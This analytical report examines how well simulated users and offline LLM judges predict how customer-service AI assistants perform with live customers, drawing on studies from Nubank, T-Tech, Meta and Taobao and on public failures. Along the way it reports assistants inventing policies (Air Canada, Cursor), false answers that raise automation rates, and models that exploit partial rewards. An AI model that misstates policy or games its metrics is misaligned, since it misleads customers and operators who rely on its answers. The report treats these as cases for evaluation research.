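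The assistant succeeded with the US participants 45.2% of the time. The simulated average was 50% by design, since it is the average of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The gap is only about five points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks where the assistant had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. Where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

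The calibration error averages the absolute sizes of the gaps, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. Seshadri and colleagues report an error of 15.1 points for US participants. The six levels have roughly equal weight, so their gaps add up to about 6 × 15.1, or 91 points. The two levels just described account for about 52 of these (30.8 + 21.0), which leaves about 39 for the other four, an average of about ten points each.

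The two averages also show that the simulator was too easy at every level except the hardest, or very nearly so. Across the six levels, the simulated success rates add up to 300 and the human ones to about 271, so people scored 29 points lower in total. Since they scored 31 points higher at the hardest level, they must have scored about 60 points lower over the other five. The 60% level accounts for 21 of those points. The remaining 39 match the combined size of the gaps at the other four levels, so people must have scored lower at all or nearly all of those levels too.

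### Why the results seem to conflict

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers are generally too easy, while Seshadri and colleagues report that they are too hard on the most difficult tasks and too easy on moderate ones. The calculation above resolves most of this disagreement because it shows that simulated customers are too easy at every level except the hardest. The way the researchers chose the hardest tasks explains part of that exception.

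They put a task in the hardest level because it had failed five times in a row, then used the same five failures to set its simulated success rate at zero. Any success with people therefore counts as the simulator having been too hard. Some of these tasks probably failed all five times by chance. A task with a 31% chance of success would still fail five times in a row about 16% of the time. This problem affects Zhou and colleagues less because they set each task's difficulty from its average over all their simulators.

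The choice of tasks also affects the overall averages. Seshadri and colleagues gave the hardest level a sixth of the weight, but GPT-4o passed 67.8% of the full set of retail tasks, so very hard tasks must be less common in the full set. An average over the full set will mostly reflect the tasks on which simulated customers are too easy.

Differences between the participants do not explain why Zhou and colleagues found the larger gap. Their participants were mostly White, and 89% had English as their main language, so they were more like the Standard American English speakers in the other study. With those speakers, the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost the same as its average with simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues also had a language model check the human conversations and discarded those in which people played their part badly, which would tend to raise the success rate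 with people.

The choice of simulator is a better explanation. The 77.8% figure comes from the most favourable of 31 models, whereas Seshadri and colleagues compared people only with GPT-4o, which also had one of the lower calibration errors in the Carnegie Mellon study. The assistants also differed, and the studies can't show how much that mattered. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as both customer and assistant, and an assistant may more easily interpret messages written in its own style.

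### Which customers the simulator misses

In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The table gives the assistant's success rate with each group and the calibration error in points.

| Age | Standard: success | Standard: error | African American: success | African American: error |
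|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 11.7 | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The 11-point difference remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It widened with age, to almost 19 points among the oldest participants, although only 22 of them were African American Vernacular speakers. A test with simulated users alone would have predicted 50% for everyone, which is about right for one group and 11 points too high for the other.

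The cause of this difference is less certain. Every speaker of one dialect was White and every speaker of the other was Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other things that vary with race in the United States. The assistant took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of African American Vernacular speakers' tasks, compared with 25.2% for the other speakers. It may have misread their messages, but the grader would record the same error if a participant had supplied the wrong detail.

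Among participants aged 18 to 34 in other countries, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Calibration errors ranged from 15.6 points in Kenya to 18.9 in India, compared with 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English.

Seshadri and colleagues tried to make the simulator more representative by telling it to be less polite. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indians, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks also moved to a different level of difficulty, which they take as a sign of how much the prompt matters, but chance could have produced a similar result. With the same prompt, a task with a true success rate of 60% would land on a different level in a second set of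 five runs about 75% of the time.

Giving the simulated customer an Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian name and home city did not consistently reduce the error either. It fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. An airline therefore can't learn how its assistant treats Kenyan passengers by giving the simulated customer a Kenyan name and home city.

### Simulators trained on real users

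Most operators simulate customers with models trained extensively as helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly to play an impatient passenger. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small model on 21.4 million human interactions. When it played τ-bench customers, it scored 93.2 for its reactions to the assistant, almost the same as the 93.5 that people scored. However, its overall User-Sim Index was only about as good as DeepSeek-V3.1's.

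In *MIMESIS*, a project at Meta, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on the user's side of real conversations and on people's own accounts of why they sent each message. They also rewarded it for 13 awkward habits they found in those accounts, such as withholding a requirement, changing the request halfway through and not answering the assistant's questions. Its calibration error was 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 when GPT-5.5 simulated the user.

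Phan and colleagues also report that their assistant passed between 82.4% and 84.4% of tasks when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer, against 63.6% with real people. The simulated and human results seem to come from different assistants. Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as theirs, but 63.6% is exactly the Carnegie Mellon figure, which came from an assistant running on GPT-5.2. A better assistant would probably have done better with people too, so part of the gap of about 20 points may come from the assistant. The gap therefore doesn't establish that newer general-purpose models are even easier customers than those of early 2026. By the same reasoning, if GPT-5.5 does only as well with a simulator as GPT-5.2 did with people, that simulator may be harder to serve than a real customer.

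Making a simulated customer more convincing can make the measured success rate less accurate. Kantharuban and Mueller (*CUEing User Simulators*, 2026) reused 483 of the Carnegie Mellon conversations, in which the assistant had succeeded 61% of the time. With GPT-5.4 Mini as a plain simulated customer, the success rate differed from that by 9 percentage points. They then added personas generated by a method from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026). An LLM judge found the new customers much harder to tell from people, but the success rate was now off by 22 points. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, the same change increased the error from 21 points to 34.

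Kantharuban and Mueller's own method learns from the differences between what real users wrote and what a simulator would have written. It cut Gemini's error to 12 points, made little difference to GPT-5.4 Mini's and increased Llama 3.1 8B's. Even at its best, it was only moderately good at predicting which conversations would fail, scoring 0.62 on a measure where random guessing would give roughly 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

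In *PersonaForge* (2026), raters who read 64 conversations could not tell simulated users from real ones, judging 72% of the simulated users and 75% of the real ones to be human. An operator still needs to compare how often the assistant succeeds with each group, because blind tests of realism don't measure that.

Tuning an assistant against a single simulator also risks fitting it to that simulator's particular behavior. In an experiment in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), researchers trained two copies of a model on retail tasks, each with a different simulated customer. When they tested both copies with both customers, each copy did better than the other with the customer it had trained on, by 3.9 points in one case and 8.8 in the other. The experiment used only 34 test tasks and one training run per copy. Still, an operator that has repeatedly adjusted its prompt using one simulator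 would be wise to run the final test with another.

### Playing a customer and being one

The people in both studies were also acting. None of them had bought an air purifier or stood to lose any money, and they were paid whether or not the assistant helped. This could bias the results in either direction. A real passenger whose holiday depends on the answer may argue for longer, or be too upset to explain the problem clearly. But she also knows what she wants, whereas a participant has to work it out from a brief.

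Some of the briefs given to participants were complicated. In one, the customer wants to split a payment between two cards or, failing that, to cancel the most expensive item, then to switch everything to the cheapest version, then to cancel the whole order. A participant who overlooks one of these conditions can cause the assistant to fail. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the participant alone for 62.2% and the assistant alone for 24.5%. In 45 failed conversations with simulated users, they blamed the user for 40.0% and the assistant for 48.9%. Some of the participants' errors, such as ambiguous answers, are ones that customers also make. Others would not arise outside an experiment, because a real customer would not forget that she came for a refund. The success rates with people are therefore more useful as evidence that simulators distort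 results than as forecasts of live performance.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) describes a method that doesn't rely on acting. It uses records of real conversations to work out what each user was trying to do, then has a simulator attempt the same thing. It compares the real and simulated conversations on eight points, including length, emotion and errors. An operator with its own chat records could do this cheaply. But the records only show how customers treated the assistant they had, so an operator can't use them to predict how the same people would respond to a new one.

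The assistants in the human studies are also no longer current. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and OpenAI has since released several successors to GPT-5.2. A newer assistant may handle three-word messages better, which would narrow the gap between simulated and real customers. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant and found that the simulators ranked in much the same order, but they did not repeat it with people.

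Neither group tested two assistants with people. Their results confirm that simulated customers can make an assistant look better than it is, but don't show whether relying on them would also lead to choosing the wrong assistant. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing assistants broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same. If one assistant succeeds with 64% of people and another with 74%, the airline would still need about 330 human conversations with each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The Carnegie Mellon researchers collected 495 conversations, all with the same assistant.

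## Whether test scores predict results with live customers

To check whether its test scores predict results with customers, an operator has to release several versions of an assistant and compare the two. Nubank and T-Tech have both done this. Nubank's engineers conclude that offline scores, from tests run before release, reliably predict results in production. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at T-Tech, a version with better offline scores for helpfulness closed fewer conversations on its own. The two findings are compatible because the companies' scores measured different things.

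### How Nubank calibrates its judges

Nubank's card-delivery assistant helps customers find out where their new card is. The engineers score it with five LLM judges, each of which answers one yes-or-no question about a conversation, such as whether the reply was concise or whether the assistant collected a full delivery address. To calibrate the judges, three of the bank's analysts labelled real conversations and explained their decisions, and the majority label counted as correct. An optimisation program then used a second model to rewrite each judge's instructions based on that judge's mistakes and the analysts' explanations.

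The judge that checks addresses began with about 12 lines of instructions. It marked as failures some conversations in which nobody needed a new card, and others in which the customer had asked for the card to go to the address on file. The rewritten instructions run to about 80 lines and have the judge first check whether the customer needs a replacement. Its accuracy rose from 69% to 89%, but a judge that always gave the more common answer would have scored 78%. Gupta and colleagues kept 30% of their 90 labelled conversations for this question, or 27, for the final test, so the judge got 24 right, three more than if it had always given the same answer.

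The four judges with published results were accurate in 73% to 89% of cases. They can still be useful for comparing versions. Suppose a judge marks 20% of failures as passes and 20% of passes as failures, and the true failure rates of two versions are 40% and 20%. The measured rates would be 44% and 32%, which understates the difference but preserves the order. A judge biased towards one version's writing style is more dangerous, because it can reverse the order.

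Gupta and colleagues also gave the same instructions to seven models and found that rewriting the instructions brought the models' verdicts much closer together. On one question, GPT-5 and o3 agreed with a kappa of 0.95. This is good evidence that the instructions are clear, but not that the verdicts are correct, since two models can make the same mistake. The judge that Nubank optimised for that question agreed with the analysts only 82% of the time.

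### Eleven versions of one assistant

Nubank tried 11 versions of the card-delivery assistant, V0 to V10, on live customers. V0 could only search help articles and transfer customers to human agents. Later versions gained a step-by-step procedure, tools for tracking deliveries, a way to detect frustration and the ability to order a replacement card. The transactional net promoter score (tNPS) rose by 37 points over the earlier version, and the share of customers who finished without a human agent rose by 29 points.

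Gupta and colleagues plot how far each version's average offline failure rate fell below V0's against how far its tNPS rose. Versions that improved more offline generally gained more tNPS. V6 hardly improved offline and gained almost no tNPS, while V8 and V10 cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and gained about 37 points of tNPS. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient.

V0 is at zero on both scales by definition, so the plot has ten informative points. Even if the correlation were 0.8, ten independent points would give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. These points are also not independent, because each version built on earlier ones.

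The differences between the versions were also unusually easy to detect. An assistant that can't order a replacement card will fail a judge's check for replacements and annoy customers who need one, so almost any sensible test would have ranked V10 above V0. Operators more often have to choose between two versions that can do the same things but word their replies differently, and the plot is little help with that choice.

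One comparison at Nubank comes closer to showing whether test scores predict live results. When engineers replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, the new model didn't look up the customer's details unless explicitly prompted to. After they added that instruction, it failed less often than GPT-4.1 on every judge except the one for conciseness, and it did better with customers. Most of the judges' scores therefore matched the live result, but an operator that cared most about conciseness would have kept the worse assistant.

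The engineers used the same scores to decide which versions to reject, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked a version that scored poorly. To find out, Nubank would have to release a few of the rejected versions, perhaps to 1% of customers.

Among Nubank's other assistants, the size of an offline improvement was a poor guide to the size of the live one. The debt-management assistant's failure rate fell by only 3.5 points, yet its tNPS rose by 40. The credit-limit assistant's failure rates on two of the three judges fell by about 15 and 11 points, but its tNPS rose by only 4.5. Offline scores may help an operator rank versions of one assistant, but not predict how much customers will notice a change.

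### How far Nubank's assistants remain behind human agents

The table gives the live results for all five assistants. The last column adds the gain to the remaining gap to show roughly how far each assistant was behind expert human agents before the change, assuming the human agents' scores stayed the same.

| Assistant | Gain in tNPS | Gain in self-service | Gap to human agents now | Implied gap before |
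|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 | −47 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 | −63.6 |
| Credit limit | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 | −11.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 | −39.4 |
| Product explanation | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 | −18.5 |

The three assistants that started furthest behind gained the most, partly because an assistant only 12 points behind human agents would have to overtake them to gain 40. A gain of 37 points therefore largely reflects how bad the earlier version was.

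Debt management is the hardest of the five jobs. The assistant has to be tactful while telling people that a loan is overdue and calculating instalment plans. It improved more on this job than on any other, but was still 23.6 points behind human agents, more than twice the next-largest gap.

The true gaps may be wider than these figures because Nubank did not assign customers to the assistant or a human agent at random. The assistant takes the conversation first and passes on the customers it can't help, so human agents probably see harder cases and people who are already annoyed. Their scores would probably be higher if they handled the easier cases too.

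Self-service fell only in product explanation, and Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to temporary failures of requests to the language model. Scores from a judge that reads finished conversations do not predict such failures.

### Rewarding claims that the assistant can support

T-Tech's assistant answers questions about a referral programme, which pays customers a bonus for inviting friends. It can look up applications and rules, but it can't change anything. Training such an assistant to imitate old replies from human agents teaches it to state things it can't check, because human agents can see records that it can't.

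Stoianov and colleagues had a language model break 2,760 old replies into 8,680 factual claims and look for each one in the assistant's sources. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims. Staff used the rest to find gaps in the documents and tools. For example, one reply included a rule that a customer's status updates within 96 hours. No document contained this rule, so an editor added it.

The supported claims then became part of the reward, the score that decides which replies the training encourages:

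reward = min(1, p × (0.3 + 0.7c) + r) × w.

Here p measures how well the evidence the assistant looked up supports its claims, and c measures how much of the supported content in the human agent's reply the assistant also covers. Both run from 0 to 1. A small bonus, r, rewards the assistant for opening the right documents. The factor w reduces the reward if the reply breaks a rule, misses what the customer wanted, or is malformed or far too long.

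Suppose a customer asks where her bonus is, and the human agent's old reply contains four supported claims. Leaving r and w aside, a reply that covers two of them and adds nothing unsupported scores 0.65. A reply that covers all four, but adds enough unsupported material to lower p to 0.5, scores 0.5. A true but useless reply that covers none of them scores 0.3.

Rewarding either quality alone worked badly. With only p in the reward, the model gave cautious answers that skipped parts of the request. With only c, a judge found unsupported claims, distortions or broken rules in 76.7% of its answers. For the final version, the model wrote eight replies in each of 4,270 past conversations, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

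### Which of T-Tech's offline scores carried over

Stoianov and colleagues tested the candidate bots offline on 500 conversations that the existing bot had failed to close. Each candidate wrote the next reply, and GPT-5.5 judged whether it contained an error and whether it addressed the customer's need. In a nine-day trial, T-Tech then randomly assigned 19,118 customers to the existing bot or one of four candidates. One candidate ran on GPT-5.5, and another was a smaller model trained to imitate it. The other two were trained with rewards, and one of these was also rewarded for writing like a human agent.

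| Candidate | Answers with errors, offline | Customer's need addressed, offline | Automation rate, live | Critical errors, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8–17.5% | 82.9–86.0% | 85.2% | n/a |
| Imitates GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| Style reward | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.6% | 2.8% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 84.4% | 0.9% |

GPT-5.5 has a range because its results depended on whether it criticised its own draft before answering. The old bot automated 63.3% of conversations.

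Neither offline score predicts the order of the live automation rates. The error rate ranks T-Tech's own three models correctly, but this would happen by chance one time in six. GPT-5.5 made about twice as many errors offline as the final model, yet it automated slightly more conversations. This is possible because a false answer can also end a conversation. For example, a customer who is wrongly promised a bonus within eight days has no reason to ask for a human agent until those eight days have passed.

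The score for addressing the customer's need was an even worse guide, since the final model had the lowest score and nearly the highest automation rate. The two measures conflict partly because handing a customer to a human agent can earn full marks offline if that is what the customer needs, but it always lowers the automation rate. In the offline test, the imitating model answered only 60.2% of customers itself, while the final model answered 88.9%.

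One offline measure, the rate of unsupported claims, nearly matched its live result. In offline tests, the judge found claims from outside the retrieved evidence in 6.0% of the imitating model's answers and 0.8% of the final model's. Trained reviewers read 800 live conversations from each model and found unsupported claims in 5.0% and 0.6% of them. The judge and the reviewers checked nearly the same thing, whether the assistant's sources supported what it said. The automation rate is much harder to predict from a single reply because it depends on what the customer does next.

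The style reward shows how a carefully checked score can still mislead. A judge compared pairs of replies with a template of a good human reply on the order of steps, amount of detail and tone. Its choices agreed reasonably well with those of human annotators on 1,500 pairs (kappa 0.63). The style version won 74.2% of untied comparisons, but it automated 78.6% of live conversations and cut human agents' working time by only 11.0%, compared with 84.4% and 28.6% for the final version.

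The judge was told to ignore whether facts about the individual customer were correct, and the style version made far more errors, both in those facts and elsewhere. These errors probably explain some of its poor result, but the two rewards also differed in how they weighed accuracy and broken rules, so the trial can't isolate the effect of style. It does show that agreement with human raters is not enough to predict results with live customers, because the raters chose the reply that looked better, while T-Tech wanted the one that would leave the customer with no reason to ask for a person.

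Customers also change what they write in response to the assistant, which a fixed set of test messages can't capture. Someone who receives a useful first answer may ask a harder question, while someone who receives boilerplate may just type "agent". *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) analyzes this problem mathematically and finds that an offline ranking is certain to match an A/B test only if the way people's messages change meets certain conditions. The simulated customers discussed earlier respond to the assistant, but not always as people would.

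### T-Tech's larger trial

T-Tech chose the final version and compared it with the old bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations in each group.

| Measure | Old bot | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Reviewed conversations with an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
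| Mean satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.45 | 4.38 |

Repeat contact fell with the new assistant, and reviewers who did not know which system they were reading found fewer errors. If the assistant had just worn customers down, automation would have risen, but more people would also have come back. This is some of the best evidence against the view that operators raise automation mainly by making people give up, at least for a service that only answers questions.

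The new assistant's advantage in repeat contact shrank, however, from 5.2 percentage points after two days to 2.9 after five. Over those three days, another 8.6% of the old bot's customers came back, compared with 10.9% of the new assistant's. Some of the apparent improvement was therefore a delay in customers coming back, which an operator that stopped counting after 48 hours would have missed.

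Errors fell almost entirely because actions unrelated to the customer's need dropped from 17.1% to 1.5%. The old bot sent customers down fixed branches and often chose the wrong one. Irrelevant advice rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, though this could be chance. The new assistant was clearly better at recognising what customers wanted, but there is less evidence that its advice was more relevant.

Satisfaction was slightly lower with the new assistant than with the old bot: the share of negative ratings was 1.6 percentage points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Customers rated only 10.1% of the old bot's conversations (roughly 1,800) and 8.8% of the new assistant's (roughly 1,600). With samples of this size, the true change in the share of negative ratings could be between a fall of about one point and a rise of about four, so T-Tech can rule out a large drop in satisfaction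 but not a modest one. Customers asked for a human agent about as often as before, in 11.7% of conversations compared with 11.8%.

Results changed again after launch. Over four full weeks, the automation rate averaged between 84% and 88%, higher than in the trial, and average satisfaction was about 4.1. These figures have no comparison group, so they don't establish that the assistant itself changed. Reviewers found errors in 12.1% of 13,615 conversations. The trial's error rate was 9.3%, but it was based on only a few hundred conversations, so the two rates may not really differ.

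### Many more experiments at Meta

Nubank's plot has only 11 versions, and T-Tech's first trial had only four new candidates. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) uses 489 comparisons between versions of a general-purpose assistant at Meta, from 27 live experiments. The aim was to predict engagement, meaning how much people used the assistant over the following week. For the offline score, a model estimated how likely the user was to come back within six hours, based on each version's replies to a fixed set of conversations.

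That score often predicted the opposite of the live result. It made 72 definite predictions on the 113 comparisons in the final test. The live result matched 24 of them, went the opposite way in 31 and was unclear in 17. All 31 opposite results were among the 32 predictions comparing versions that used models from different capability tiers.

Li and colleagues then corrected the score with a formula fitted to earlier experiments. One of the formula's inputs was whether the new model came from a higher or lower tier than the old one. The corrected score made 75 definite predictions on the same comparisons. Live experiments confirmed 58 of them, contradicted none and were unclear on 17. Meta already used five other offline evaluators. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, live experiments confirmed fewer than half of each evaluator's definite predictions.

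This supports Nubank's method in one respect, because an offline score became useful once the company had checked it against live results. But such checks can take a lot of evidence. Li and colleagues used 552 comparisons from 19 experiments to choose their formula, and few customer-service operators could collect that many. The correction barely helped with comparisons within a tier, which include most changes to a prompt. The score predicted those results only moderately well with or without it.

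The target would also need to change. A person who returns to a general assistant within six hours may have found it useful, but if Petra returns to the airline that soon, something has probably gone wrong with her refund.

### An old bot is an easy opponent

Every result depends on what the operator compares the assistant with. Both main studies used the company's older system as the baseline, as did Airbnb when it tested its new structure. This is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to upgrade, but it can't show whether customers would have been better off with a person.

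Earlier trials at T-Tech show how much the choice of baseline can matter. Borovkov and colleagues measured how long human agents spent on each customer. Their system cut that time by 39% compared with human agents working alone, from 227 seconds to 139. It cut the time by 16% compared with a conventional chatbot and scripted steps, from 125 seconds to 105. The figures come from separate trials of different configurations, so they aren't exactly comparable, but a vendor could truthfully advertise either one.

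Results can change direction when human agents are the baseline. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from August 2024 at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, covering 647 human agents and 680,676 conversations. One group of agents handled every request themselves. The other supervised an AI assistant as it handled standard requests, and took over when necessary. On standard requests, conversations were 16.8% shorter with the assistant and customers came back about as often, but ratings were 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale.

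Customers rated conversations that the assistant finished alone 0.858 points lower than similar ones handled by human agents, even though the assistant's conversations were 64.6% shorter and led to no more repeat contact. When software called in a human agent because the customer was already frustrated, the rating fell by 0.928 points and repeat contact rose by six percentage points. These two comparisons are weaker than the main one because the researchers matched similar conversations afterwards instead of assigning them at random. They still suggest that customers can be less satisfied even when their problem is solved equally well.

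An operator that looked only at its overall average would have missed the decline on standard requests, because the trial found no significant change in ratings across all conversations. Standard requests made up 5.8% of conversations, and ratings on the rest rose by 0.091 points, apparently because the supervising agents could give them more attention. The assistant dates from 2024, and a current one might do better. Borovkov and colleagues compared their newer system with human agents working alone and found no significant difference in how correctly the two resolved cases, but the results were scored by human agents, not customers.

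Meituan's CARE had a more demanding baseline, since its small model had to replace GPT-5.4. Jiang and colleagues define an acceptable replacement as one that costs less, commits no more serious violations and provides service within a set margin of the old model's quality. The model must meet all three conditions under each set of procedures and tools, because the average could look good even if one service got worse. They also warn against relying too heavily on ratings, because most customers never leave one and those who do may be rating a late courier or cold food rather than the AI's service.

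### Which trials companies publish

Companies decide which trials to publish, and successes make better papers and advertisements. If 20 operators test an assistant and only the five with good results write about it, readers will think assistants nearly always help. All five of Nubank's published deployments raised tNPS, but Gupta and colleagues don't say how many other assistants the bank tried and abandoned.

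Luck and selection can't plausibly explain the largest gains. Another Nubank trial, of a different model in its card assistant, measured the change in tNPS to within about 2.8 points either way. If the bank tested ten useless versions with that precision and published only the best result, it would report a gain of about two points on average, not 37. Selective publication is more likely to make such gains seem more typical than they are, because companies with poor records, unclear policies or unhappy customers may never write a paper.

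When a company picks a version partly because it did well in a trial, that trial's results also tend to exaggerate the version's advantage. T-Tech's final model beat the old bot by 21.1 points in the first trial and by 17.5 in the second. The second figure is the better estimate, though the two trials may differ in other ways.

Some unfavourable results do get published. Apart from the Taobao trial, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an Alibaba experiment in which AI helped human agents write their replies. Most of the five groups of agents answered faster or about as fast with the help, but in one group replies took about 9% longer and one of the two measures of repeat contact rose by 3.5 percentage points. Stoianov and colleagues also published their losing candidates and the lower satisfaction scores, which makes their favourable figures easier to trust.

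Bad results don't necessarily stop a launch. Alibaba gave the Taobao assistant to all of its human agents the day after the trial ended.

A company could make its results more convincing by stating in advance which measure will decide the outcome and how long the trial will run. It could not then choose 48 hours over five days after seeing both. Even Li and colleagues, who computed every offline prediction before the live experiment began, chose how to analyse the results afterwards. They list fixing that plan in advance as one of their next steps.

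## What public failures, customer surveys and regulators show

Companies decide which trials to publish, but they can't keep every failure private, because customers post screenshots, journalists follow them up, and tribunals publish rulings. The cases that become public tend to be striking and easy to prove, so they are a poor guide to how often assistants fail. They are more useful for learning how a failure happened and how the operator responded.

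### Air Canada's bereavement fares

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page that excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November, but the airline refused to pay it.

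The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Tribunal member Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. To win such a case, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

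Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Nor did customers have to check one part of the site against another. The award came to 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (The ticket prices listed in the ruling add up to ten dollars more than the total it uses, so Moffatt seems to have received slightly too little.)

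The decision carries limited legal weight. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards it as a small extension of existing law on automated tools. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, so an operator with better evidence might have a stronger defence.

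The invented airline could owe Colm money on the same reasoning, but only if he had acted on what the assistant told him. He would have a loss to claim if the assistant wrongly promised him a refund and he bought a ticket with another carrier because of that promise. If he was only disappointed that the refund didn't arrive, his claim would probably fail.

The chatbot misstated Air Canada's policy, and nobody outside the airline knows why. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt's conversation took place more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an employee may well have written the misleading reply in advance. Although the case is good evidence about who is responsible for a chatbot's answers, we can therefore learn little about language models from it. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the day of the first booking to ask about the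 size of the discount, and there is no evidence that the employee who answered mentioned the rule about late claims.

### Cursor, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

A case from April 2025 more clearly involves a language model. Cursor, a programming tool, was logging users out when they switched between computers. One user emailed the company, and a support bot signing as "Sam" replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. Other users read about the reply online, and some announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised publicly, blamed an AI support bot and said that the company would label AI replies to support emails.

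The public accounts don't establish why the bot made an unsupported statement, including what documents it had, whether its instructions told it what to do when it had no answer, or whether anything checked its replies. A technical fault caused the logouts. A better model might have admitted that it didn't know the cause, but it could not have given the customer the right answer without access to information about the fault.

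Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person.

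Klarna changed its view of how many people it needed alongside the assistant, and many people took this as proof that the assistant had failed. But the company kept the assistant and gave it more work, and in November 2025 estimated that it was doing the work of 853 agents. It is unclear which customers had received worse service, or why the problem did not show up in the early satisfaction figures. In its 2024 announcement, Klarna gave no separate results for customers with difficult cases.

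Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which is often listed with these cases, misjudged how many staff it needed. In July 2025, the bank announced that it would cut 45 jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The employees' union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August, the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and accepted that its assessment had been wrong. Neither side's account shows that the bot broke a rule or misled a caller. The bank may have credited the bot with a temporary dip in calls, a mistake that is easy to make without a control group.

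### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

Public cases can't establish a failure rate because they show neither the total number of failures nor the number of conversations. At Klarna's first-month volume, an assistant that invented a policy once in 100,000 conversations would do so about 23 times a month, and any of those could become a news story. A small company's assistant that invented policies 100 times as often, but handled 10,000 conversations a month, would do so only ten times a month, perhaps without anyone noticing.

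Whether a failure becomes public also depends on who loses by it. Moffatt had a screenshot, an exact sum to claim and the patience to pursue it for 15 months. If the invented airline's assistant refunds Colm by mistake, he has no reason to complain. Ines, whose flight moved by nine hours, doesn't complain either, because she believes the assistant was right to refuse her. A caller who hears a false promise from a voice assistant usually has no recording of it. Human agents' wrong answers seldom make the news, so counting headlines can't show whether people or assistants are less reliable.

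### What customers say they would do

Surveys include customers whose problems never made the news. The research and advisory company Gartner surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience (Gartner, 2026).

That figure measures what customers intend to do. Someone who swears never to use a chatbot again may still use one at midnight, when no human agent is on duty. Nearly half of customers say they are willing to use a chatbot, yet adoption remains low, according to an IT-Online interview with Gartner analyst Eric Keller. An operator could measure behaviour directly by comparing how many customers choose chat the next time they need help, depending on whether their first chat went well or badly. The two groups might differ in other ways, such as how hard their problems were,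 but the result would be closer to what the operator wants to know.

Gartner (2023) reported that just 25% of people who had used a chatbot in their latest service contact would use it again. That figure and the 27% don't show a trend in either direction, because the older question covered everyone who had used a chatbot, including those who were happy with it, while the newer one concerns only bad experiences.

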